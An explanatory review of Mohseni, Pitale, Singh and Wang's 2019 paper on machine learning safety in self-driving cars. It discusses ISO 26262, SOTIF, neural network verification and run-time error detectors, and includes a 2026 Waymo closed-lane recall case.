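# "Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles" (Mohseni, Pitale, Singh and Wang, 2019)

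## The paper and the two car safety standards it starts from

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, is a short review of methods for making the machine learning software in self-driving cars safer. A machine learning program gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Self-driving cars depend on machine learning to recognise their surroundings and plan their movements. The car industry's safety standards were developed for electronic parts and conventionally written software and fit learned components badly, so the paper looks at what engineers can do in the meantime.

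Sina Mohseni worked at both Texas A&M University and the chip maker NVIDIA, Mandar Pitale at NVIDIA in California, Vasu Singh at NVIDIA in Munich, and Zhangyang Wang at Texas A&M. They posted the paper online in December 2019. The eight-page paper then appeared in the proceedings of SafeAI, a workshop held in New York on 7 February 2020 alongside the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It contains no new experiment. They summarise three systems of their own and otherwise sort other people's research, with the stated aim of helping machine learning scientists and safety engineers "find a common ground". The paper is best read as an attempt to translate between the hazards, requirements and tests that safety engineers work with and the datasets and error rates that machine learning researchers use.

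### What a perception network does, and three ways to count its errors

A perception network turns raw sensor data into a description of the road. A camera delivers each frame as a grid of numbers, one set for each pixel. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, each combining the previous layer's results using adjustable weights. For object detection, the network outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. Planning software then chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the boxes, so it can't account for a pedestrian the network misses.

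No programmer wrote down what a pedestrian looks like. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct answers for a large set of examples and adjusts the weights to shrink the discrepancy. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives the quantity that this procedure makes small:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $h$ is the model, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ the right answer, $L$ the penalty for a wrong answer and $m$ the number of training examples. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the training error, the share of training examples the model gets wrong.

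The test error is the same average over examples that the developers held back from training. Operational error is the model's error rate in real use. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in its training images, 3% in its test images and 6% on the road in a rainier city. Developers can measure the two-point gap between training and test error before the car leaves the laboratory. Mohseni and colleagues call this gap the generalisation error. The further three points appear only on the road, where nobody supplies the correct answers.

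Varshney gives several reasons why operational error can be the worst of the three. The training examples may come from different conditions than those in which the model is later used. They may also come from the right conditions but include very few rare cases, so the model's output in those cases depends on assumptions its designers built in. Finally, any deployed system handles a finite number of cases, so a model with an excellent average can still do badly on those particular cases. A good score on a large test set is useful but, as Mohseni and colleagues insist, nowhere near enough.

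### ISO 26262: harm from parts that malfunction

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. The first edition, from 2011, covered passenger cars up to 3,500 kilograms; the second, from December 2018, covers all road vehicles except mopeds. The standard defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, so it does not demand zero risk.

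Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the ways a malfunction could endanger people and rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4, according to how often the car is in a situation where the harm could happen. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, with higher ratings when a driver is less likely to prevent the harm in time.

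The three ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (the lowest) to D (the highest). An event rated S3, E4 and C3 gets level D, and each step down on any one scale generally lowers the level by one. A fatal, uncontrollable hazard that can arise only in very rare conditions (E1) therefore drops three steps, to level A. Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality management. Typical levels are D for loss of braking on all wheels, C for loss of braking on the rear wheels, B for headlight failure and A for tail light failure. The ratings involve judgement, so two manufacturers can reach different levels for similar hazards. Controllability also means something different in a robotaxi, where there is no driver on board to step in.

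For each hazardous event, the engineers then set a safety goal, such as "the car must not lose all braking", and give it the same level as the event. They break the goal down into functional safety requirements, and those into hardware and software requirements. The standard prescribes stricter design and testing methods for higher levels.

For software, Part 6 of the standard arranges this work as a V. Down the left side, engineers go from software safety requirements to an architecture, and from the architecture to the design of single units, which programmers turn into code at the bottom. Up the right side come the tests, each opposite the design stage that it checks:

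| Design stage | Matching test | What the test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Software safety requirements | Software verification tests | The finished software does what the requirements demand |
| Software architecture | Integration tests | The units work together as the architecture lays down |
| Unit design | Unit tests | Each unit meets its design, and the tests exercise enough of its code |

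For example, the brakes might be required to respond to a valid command within a fixed time. In the architecture, one unit might check the command and another might pass it to the brakes. Unit tests check each unit, integration tests check the hand-over between them, and a verification test measures the overall response time. An auditor can trace the requirement to particular lines of code and from there to a test result. This works only if somebody can write down, at every level, what the software should do.

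### SOTIF: harm although nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by failed parts, such as a camera that loses power. Engineers can foresee this failure and design for it with a power monitor, a second camera or a controlled stop. But a car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, for example when the neural network that processes the camera's images mistakes a person in an unusual costume for a signpost. ISO 26262 does not cover hazards of this kind, or those that come from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who relies on an assistance function to drive the car unsupervised.

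The standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, covers these hazards. Mohseni and colleagues worked from ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 pre-standard. ISO replaced it in 2022 with a full international standard, ISO 21448.

SOTIF adds a second hazard analysis to the one in ISO 26262. This analysis covers inadequate performance, poor situational awareness, foreseeable misuse and weaknesses in the interface between car and human. If the resulting risk is too high, the engineers change the function and analyse it again. They then need a verification and validation plan to support the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

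The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the function behaves hazardously in them and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers must improve the function or limit where and when it may run. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation, test driving and reports from the field, and each discovery moves a scenario to the known group. Developers must shrink both hazardous groups until the residual risk is acceptable. Because they can't list scenarios they haven't found, they can only argue indirectly that the risk from the unknown group is acceptable.

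Mohseni and colleagues explain the two groups with machine learning examples. Their example of an unknown unsafe situation is an input from outside the training distribution, meaning one unlike the data the model learned from. Their example of a known unsafe situation is an input from outside the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. These examples are helpful but would mislead if read as definitions. "Known" in the standard refers to what the developers know and isn't directly related to the training data. A team may know that its dataset contains no snow, which makes snow a known problem even though it is an out-of-distribution input. Low sun may blind a camera on a road inside the design domain. A model can also fail on a scene that closely resembles its training images, in a way nobody has discovered yet.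 Detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore covers only part of what SOTIF requires.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran into a SOTIF-type hazard in autumn 2026. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the construction zone entries. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives a wider count from the recall documents of eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The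 recall covers 4,488 vehicles.

The published evidence does not establish that a network failed to detect the cones. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes official wording about "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which covers both perception and response. Waymo had given more detail about similar events that spring in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. In six events in Phoenix in April, its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the defect was that its cars wrongly gave avoiding other freeway hazards priority over the construction zone "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. If a car detects the cones but drives between them to avoid something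 else, the fault is in its planning, and a better detector would not fix it.

None of these accounts mentions a broken part, so the case fits SOTIF better than ISO 26262. ISO 26262 would apply to any code that turned out to depart from its own specification. The case also shows how hard it can be to reduce a known hazard. Waymo knew of the problem by April and had updated every affected car by 29 June. California's regulator told KQED, for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents came after those earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo changed its software again on 6 November, as Wilkins reports, and three more cars entered coned-off lanes within days. In late November it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). All this happened on freeways that Waymo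 was serving at the time, so even a well-known hazard can lie inside the area of service.

Rivers cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure differs in kind from the paper's evidence because it compares the outcomes of a whole fleet and does not isolate the effect of any one technique.

### Four strategies from older engineering

The two standards set out what a manufacturer has to achieve. To organise the methods for achieving it, Mohseni and colleagues use four general strategies of safety engineering that Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied to machine learning in 2016. Varshney defines safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty about harmful events. He uses "risk" for the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and "uncertainty" for situations where they are unknown. Ordinary training deals with risk but largely ignores uncertainty.

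Inherently safe design removes a hazard from the system instead of controlling it. Varshney's example is an airship without hydrogen, which needs no device to stop flammable gas from igniting. Safety reserves are spare capacity. If a cable can hold up to 1,000 kilograms and its designers planned for a load of 200, the safety factor is five and the safety margin is 800 kilograms. Safe fail means a system stays safe when it stops doing its job, as with electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers and the dead man's switch on a train. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core function, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

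The paper's central table lists eight groups of techniques under three of these strategies, with two or three representative studies for each group. The table uses the term "safety margin" for Varshney's safety reserves.

| Strategy | Techniques that Mohseni and colleagues file under it |
|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Design specification; implementation transparency; formal verification |
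| Safe fail | Uncertainty estimation; detection of errors on familiar inputs; detection of errors on out-of-distribution inputs |
| Safety margin | Generalisation to new domains; robustness to corrupted or disturbed inputs |

The table has no row for procedural safeguards. The paper discusses them briefly at the end, focusing mostly on interfaces that would show drivers and passengers how certain the system is. The scheme also excludes deliberate attacks on a model, because the authors consider them a security issue.

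The first row, inherently safe design, fits least well. Varshney proposed using only models that people can interpret and excluding input features with no causal connection to the outcome, to keep hazardous quirks in the data out of the finished model. Much of the transparency research in the table instead tries to explain a large network after training, which may help an engineer find a hazard but does not remove it. Mohseni and colleagues concede that inherently safe AI is still far off, and they focus on the other two rows, mainly on run-time monitors for safe fail and robust training for the safety margin.

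The table's rows correspond closely to the five places where, in the paper's analysis, learned components fall short of the standards. Three of the five belong with inherently safe design, one with safe fail and one with the safety margin. The table does not rank the techniques or estimate how much risk each one removes, so a manufacturer who has to argue under SOTIF that the residual risk is acceptable can find candidate techniques in it but will have to get those estimates elsewhere.

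## Five requirements that learned components do not meet

The paper bases its table of techniques on the argument that ISO 26262 and SOTIF assume software that engineers can specify, trace from requirement to code, and verify, none of which is possible with deep neural networks. Mohseni and colleagues do not expect this to change soon, so they concentrate on run-time monitors and robust training.

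Mohseni, Pitale, Singh and Wang divide the mismatch into five gaps: design specification, implementation transparency, testing and verification, performance and robustness, and run-time monitoring. All five apply to a network that has to recognise pedestrians.

### How much of ISO 26262 depends on written code

Mohseni and colleagues state that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine learning models, as evidence that the standards assume conventional software. The original finding, from *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), is narrower. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard, of which 34 apply to single units of software. About 40% of those 34, or roughly 14, have no meaning for a learned component. One example is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose. Other techniques apply directly,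 such as fault injection, where engineers break links in a network or change its weights at random and observe the effect. Some need adapting, such as the walk-through, where reviewers go through a program step by step.

The other 41 techniques concern the software's architecture. Salay and colleagues assumed that programmers would still design the architecture and would use networks only inside single units. If one large network steered the car, fewer of the listed techniques would probably apply.

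A percentage of techniques also doesn't show which ones matter. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in Part 6 and calculates how many of the verification and testing methods remain usable when engineers lack either a specification or an implementation they can read. It weights each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and averages over the four integrity levels.

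| What the engineers have | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| A readable implementation but no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification but no readable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian recogniser usually has neither. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that case, but the score cannot exceed 26% for verification or 52% for testing, the lower figure in each column.

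The claim about the standards is sound for ISO 26262, which relies on rigorous development and doesn't focus on measured error rates. It is weaker for SOTIF, which treats a network as a black box and mainly addresses its performance.

### Nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

ISO 26262 requires each software unit to have a specification detailed enough to implement. Engineers can write "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" and trace that requirement to the hazard of hitting someone, but they have difficulty defining a pedestrian in enough detail to implement it.

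Salay and Czarnecki try to specify "pedestrian" with two kinds of rule. A sufficient condition picks out things that definitely belong to the class, for example a standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. This leaves out a person in a wheelchair and anyone whose head is behind a parked van. A necessary condition excludes things that fail to meet it, for example the condition that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. Most signposts are also less than eight feet tall, so this condition does not exclude them. The rules also use words such as "leg" and "head", which are no easier to define in terms of pixels than "pedestrian" is.

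A training set doesn't replace a specification, because a specification covers every possible input and a training set gives the right answer for only a finite number of them. A network can match all of its training examples and still have learned something other than what its designers intended.

Salay and colleagues suggest several ways to work without a full specification. Engineers can write partial specifications, such as the height limit, and use them to discard false detections or check the trained network. They can specify the training data, for instance by requiring it to cover certain situations, and verify that it meets the specification. They can also run redundant recognisers, built from different models and training sets, and treat disagreement as a sign that one has failed. All of these measures seem worth taking, but each has a limit. A height rule does not help detect pedestrians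 the network has missed, data requirements cover only the situations somebody thought of, and comparing recognisers does not reveal a mistake they all make.

Salay and Czarnecki go further and propose that developers use machine learning only where they can't completely specify the task. Developers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and implement it with radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and conventional signal processing. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, this would be enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting people. In their example, the car needs to distinguish a pedestrian from another obstacle only when it can't avoid hitting one of them. That exception looks too narrow, because drivers slow down for a child at the kerb but not for a postbox, and a car that detects only obstacles can't make this distinction.

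Mohseni and colleagues suggest two practical ways to address this gap: breaking a learned component into smaller ones with simpler tasks, and using a toolkit called VerifAI. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) describe writing a formal specification for a perception component as "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Their toolkit avoids the need for one by analysing the component as part of a complete system and checking a requirement on that system.

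Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) had argued for the same approach in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. Their example of a system-level requirement is that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. Checking this in simulation requires no definition of a pedestrian, because the simulator already has the position of every object. The difficulty is then to make the simulated world resemble the real one. Seshia and colleagues concede that for rush-hour city traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter.

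### Tracing a requirement through the weights

Under ISO 26262, an auditor should be able to trace a requirement, such as detecting pedestrians, into the design. In a neural network, the learned information about pedestrians is spread across a very large number of weights, and no group of them corresponds to the requirement.

As a remedy, Mohseni and colleagues discuss methods for explaining a network's output. One method, VisualBackProp, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Applied to a network trained to steer a car, it picked out lane markings, road edges and parked vehicles. This is reassuring about the images examined, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will rely on similar features in other images. Mohseni and colleagues accept that nobody has shown such methods to be complete enough for traceability. In practice, designers use them mainly to improve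 their networks.

Salay and Czarnecki point out that some methods generate a justification a human might give, without describing the computation that took place, and they reject these methods as safety evidence. Salay and colleagues also note that retraining, even on the same data, can produce a network with a very different internal structure, so an auditor who had traced a requirement through one version might have to start again with the next.

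### Testing, and what "provably NP-hard" means

Under ISO 26262, developers measure how thoroughly their unit tests exercise the code. Depending on the integrity level, tests may have to run every statement, take every branch, or show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. These measures are nearly useless for a neural network, because its code is mostly multiplications and additions, and a single image runs nearly all of it. Researchers have proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, the number of units in the network that at least one test input activates. But this number can be high even if the test images omit important cases, such as a person in a wheelchair.

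Formal verification would replace testing on samples with proof. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. Mohseni and colleagues, citing Seshia and colleagues, write that verification is "provably NP-hard" for deep networks because of the high dimensionality of the data. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

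The claim is correct for an important class of networks, but the citation and the explanation are doubtful. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) contains the proof. The October 2017 version of the article by Seshia and colleagues does not. It describes the verification of AI-based systems in general as "likely to be undecidable", a looser statement about whole systems.

Their proof covers networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The question is whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, for example "the inputs lie in this range and the output is above 5". Katz and colleagues show that this question can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. In 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false statements, and must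 decide whether some assignment makes at least one statement in every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU handles a clause:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

The output $y$ is 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. A final layer adds up the outputs of all $n$ clauses, and the constraint requires the total to be $n$. A further step deals with inputs between 0 and 1. Any program that could always answer the network question quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed answer can be checked quickly by running the network on it.

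The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because each can be on or off and $n$ of them can create up to $2^n$ cases. Without them the network would be a linear function, and standard methods could answer the question efficiently even with many inputs. The result also concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues still proved properties of 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Engineers could specify this property because the networks have five inputs, each with a physical meaning, such as speed or course.

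### What verifiers can do in 2026

Current verifiers mostly work by bound propagation. They start with the range of each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each later value. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which the simplest version loses precision. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and let $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both $y$ values lie between −2 and 2, so treating them as independent puts their sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. Better methods keep track of such dependencies. When the bounds are still too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem, for instance by treating one ReLU as on and then as off, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

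These tools have become much stronger since 2019. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108 problems.

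A 94% success rate is still a poor guide to what a carmaker could prove, because many of the networks are small and some are deliberately simplified versions of real ones. The object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of a well-known detector with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. The image-classifying transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of their images correctly.

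The usual property, local robustness, is also modest. It means that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than a small amount. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. One network in the competition classifies 83.5% of small photographs correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 of the full colour range. Another classifies 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5% for changes of up to 8/255.

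Memory also limits verification, because standard tools need a network's weights and the matrices for its bounds to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged. The verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-place tool and one for the winner. They call network verification an open problem, as did Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

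Even a perfect verifier would need a specification to check. Local robustness only requires that small changes to the input don't alter the answer, so a network that reliably fails to see a wheelchair user can satisfy it. One of the 2026 benchmarks partly solves this problem. A network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances nearly agree. This supplies the specification that real photographs lack, but the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. For perception, the lack of specifications therefore looks harder to overcome than the computational limits, and Mohseni and colleagues' pessimism about it has held up well.

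### Performance and run-time monitoring

Mohseni and colleagues propose robust training to meet SOTIF's requirements for performance and robustness. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data alone can make the error rate low enough for functions with a high integrity level, because there are so many possible scenes. They would also require fault tolerance, which means designing the system on the assumption that the recogniser will sometimes fail.

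Both standards suggest run-time monitors as one form of fault tolerance. A conventional monitor applies rules to catch a software crash, a brief hardware error or a car leaving its operational design domain. These rules don't catch a network that misses a pedestrian, because its output is still a normal list of boxes, with one missing. Mohseni and colleagues therefore turn to detectors that estimate when a network's output is wrong. Many of these detectors are also learned, so they have the same problems of specification, transparency and verification.

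Engineers can limit the effects of a network's mistakes even if its behavior is hard to specify and verify. This weakens Mohseni and colleagues' case for relying mainly on error detectors and robust training. Salay and colleagues suggest restricting the learned component to a "safety envelope", a set of actions already known to be safe. Seshia and colleagues point to an existing design called Simplex, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simpler, formally verified backup. Mohseni and colleagues do mention degrading the system gracefully after a fault, for example by handing control to the driver, but they give far more space to detectors.

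### End-to-end driving networks

PilotNet, the first network the paper names as a "perception unit", also handles steering. Its developers used an end-to-end design, training it to turn camera images directly into steering commands without separate software for detecting lanes or planning a path.

Salay and colleagues had used the same network as an example of the end-to-end learning that ISO 26262 should not encourage. The standard assumes a stable hierarchy of components, each with its own function. An end-to-end network has no such components, and any internal structure that emerges in training can change when developers retrain it. Such a network can also need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. Mohseni and colleagues base their gaps on this analysis but don't adopt its advice against end-to-end learning, although their suggestion to split learned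 components into smaller ones is consistent with it.

The industry has nevertheless moved towards end-to-end driving. Tesla adopted it for city streets in its driver assistance software in 2024. In January 2026, NVIDIA, where three of the paper's four authors worked, presented Alpamayo, a family of driving models. These models produce a written chain of reasoning along with a planned path. The written reasoning would help with traceability only if it reflected the computation behind the path. Salay and Czarnecki draw the same distinction between explanations and justifications.

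NVIDIA's safety case for its driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA relies on an architecture in which an end-to-end network drives the car while a conventionally engineered safety stack runs in parallel as a guardrail. This resembles the backup design that Seshia and colleagues recommended, and it makes the simpler requirement to detect obstacles valuable again. The safety stack is useful only if it detects hazards that the network misses.

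### Newer standards

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles that builds on ISO 26262 and SOTIF. It addresses all five gaps, mostly through other kinds of evidence. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system and set requirements for its data, much as Salay and colleagues had proposed. They then choose suitable models and architectures, test and analyse the result, and plan monitoring and other measures for after release. They use all of this to build an assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

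ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems as a whole, and ISO has also begun work on a third edition of ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 does not define a pedestrian either, so the assurance argument for a pedestrian recogniser still has to rest on partial rules, carefully chosen data and measured error rates.

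## Safe fail: detecting the model's errors on the road

For a car to fail safely, Mohseni and colleagues propose a run-time monitor for the model, an alarm when the output is probably wrong, and a fallback, which in the paper is usually the driver. In their cruise control example, a brief sensor fault disrupts the software, and a monitor detects the error, warns the driver and lets them take over. They want the same protection for networks that misclassify or miss objects.

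"Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles" groups detectors by the errors they target. Uncertainty estimation measures how uncertain each of the model's outputs is. In-distribution error detectors flag mistakes on inputs that resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs that don't, such as a road sign that never appeared in training. The paper describes these groups as overlapping.

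### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

A classifier already produces numbers that look like confidence. Its last layer calculates a raw score $z_i$ for each class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network knows only pedestrians, cars and signposts, and a kangaroo produces raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 for them. Softmax then gives "pedestrian" 97.6%, although the right answer isn't on the list, because it only compares the known classes with one another. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call softmax only a normalisation technique and note that it often gives overconfident predictions. In networks built from ReLUs, the raw scores can also keep growing as inputs get further from the training data, and doubling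 the kangaroo's scores would raise "pedestrian" to 99.96%.

Some errors come with no score at all: PilotNet gives only a steering angle, and a missed pedestrian may leave no box to check.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether low confidence could reveal missed objects in lidar data. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame with an error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen frame without one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Using the detector's low confidence as the alarm scored 0.436, worse than guessing. This is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, and so have a higher top confidence score.

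### Uncertainty estimation

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which discourages the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network $T$ times and measure how much the outputs $y_t$ vary around their average $\bar{y}$:

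$$s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t - \bar{y})^2$$

If all the steering angles fall within a degree of one another, the prediction hardly depends on which units are active. If they range from ten degrees left to twenty degrees right, the car should not rely on the average. A deep ensemble produces a similar spread from the predictions of several separately trained networks.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Mohseni and colleagues cite Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal's dropout monitor for PilotNet, which needs 128 passes through the network for each estimate. At 30 camera frames a second, that means 3,840 passes a second instead of 30. In 2025, Ferreira and colleagues still found that approximate methods either needed too much computation or were not reliable enough for safety-critical systems, though they expected that this could change soon.

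The paper also mislabels one kind of uncertainty these methods measure, tying "aleatoric" uncertainty to unknown samples. In standard usage, aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a distant figure six pixels high might be a child or a bollard, and more training images would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and suitable training data can reduce it. An animal absent from the training data is therefore a case of epistemic uncertainty.

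A network can learn to output a noise estimate with its answer in a single pass, but that estimate may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. A monitor can better detect such inputs by measuring disagreement between dropout passes or ensemble members.

### Errors on familiar inputs

A model can also be wrong about kinds of scenes that are common in its training data. One protection is a reject option, where the model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong. If it abstains on the 100 images with the lowest confidence, and these include 30 of the errors, the error rate on the remaining 900 falls from 5% to 2.2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv, whose work the paper cites, showed how to set the threshold to keep this rate below a chosen limit. They later built SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and to reject at the same time. Ferreira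 and colleagues object that any change to such a built-in monitor means retraining the whole model. Abstaining is also harder in a car than in a photo archive, because the car has to keep driving when its model abstains.

PilotNet has no confidence score to threshold, so catching its errors requires a different kind of detector. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained one network to predict steering and speed from video and a second to predict whether the first would fail within the next two seconds. They split about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three parts: one to train the driving network, one to train the failure predictor and one to test both. The failure predictor therefore learned from realistic errors, which the driving network made on sequences it had not trained on.

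In the test, a human took over in the scenes with the highest predicted risk. This prevented more failures than handing over at regular intervals for the same share of the driving time, or using dropout uncertainty to choose when to hand over. The measure is useful because it shows how much manual driving the alarms require.

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) gave the failure predictor a different input, saliency maps, which are the highlighted images that VisualBackProp produces. They trained PilotNet, the "teacher", on 54,000 frames from one front camera. They used a weakly trained version to create the maps because a highly accurate teacher would have produced too few failures to learn from. A "student" network with the same architecture then learned to predict the teacher's steering error from each map.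 They counted any error above five degrees as a failure.

| Steering wheel angle | Failures caught using saliency maps | Failures caught using camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

Saliency maps helped most in gentle steering, but even there the student missed 58% of the failures. In the sharpest turns they made no difference. The paper suggests that the higher catch rates in sharp turns may result from the teacher's poor performance there. The catch rates are hard to interpret because the paper reports no false alarm rate, and a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would catch 100% of failures.

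The definition of failure is also questionable. PilotNet had no route information, so at a junction it could steer safely into one road while the human driver took another, and that would count as a failure. The experiment is reasonable evidence that saliency maps contain information about errors, but it doesn't show that the student would make a usable alarm.

### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

*Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) adds extra outputs to a classifier for images that belong to none of its classes. One of the paper's classifiers sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and has five additional "reject classes".

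The network first learns the ten normal classes in the usual way. It then trains on a mixture of labelled normal images and unlabelled outliers, with a loss in two parts:

$$L_{total} = L_{in} + \lambda L_{out}$$

$$L_{in} = -\log P(y \mid x), \qquad L_{out} = -\log P(t \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class for a normal image $x$, and $t$ is one of the reject classes for an outlier. Each part is small when the network gives the intended class a high probability. The factor $\lambda$, set to 5, controls the weight of the outliers.

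The training algorithm generates "pseudo-labels" for the outliers, so nobody has to label them. If the network already places an outlier in a reject class, that class becomes $t$. If it assigns the outlier to a normal class such as "cat", the algorithm picks a reject class at random. In use, the alarm score is the sum of the probabilities of all the reject classes. A single pass gives both the classification and the alarm score, which takes less computation than dropout sampling.

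Mohseni and colleagues compared their method with two others. The simpler one raises an alarm when the largest softmax value is low. The other, an older method called Outlier Exposure, also uses outliers in training, but it trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the normal classes when the input is an outlier. The table gives the share of normal CIFAR-10 images that set off a false alarm when each detector catches 95% of the outliers.

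| Outliers | Largest softmax value | Outlier Exposure | Reject classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.49% | 8.41% | 3.62% |
| Textures | 43.27% | 14.9% | 3.07% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 44.78% | 19.07% | 10.86% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 38.31% | 15.20% | 4.27% |
| Other small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 43.12% | 26.59% | 30.07% |

The method is very good at detecting outliers that look nothing like the normal images. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar in style but show other things, it raises more false alarms than Outlier Exposure, although its AUROC is slightly higher (0.938 against 0.929).

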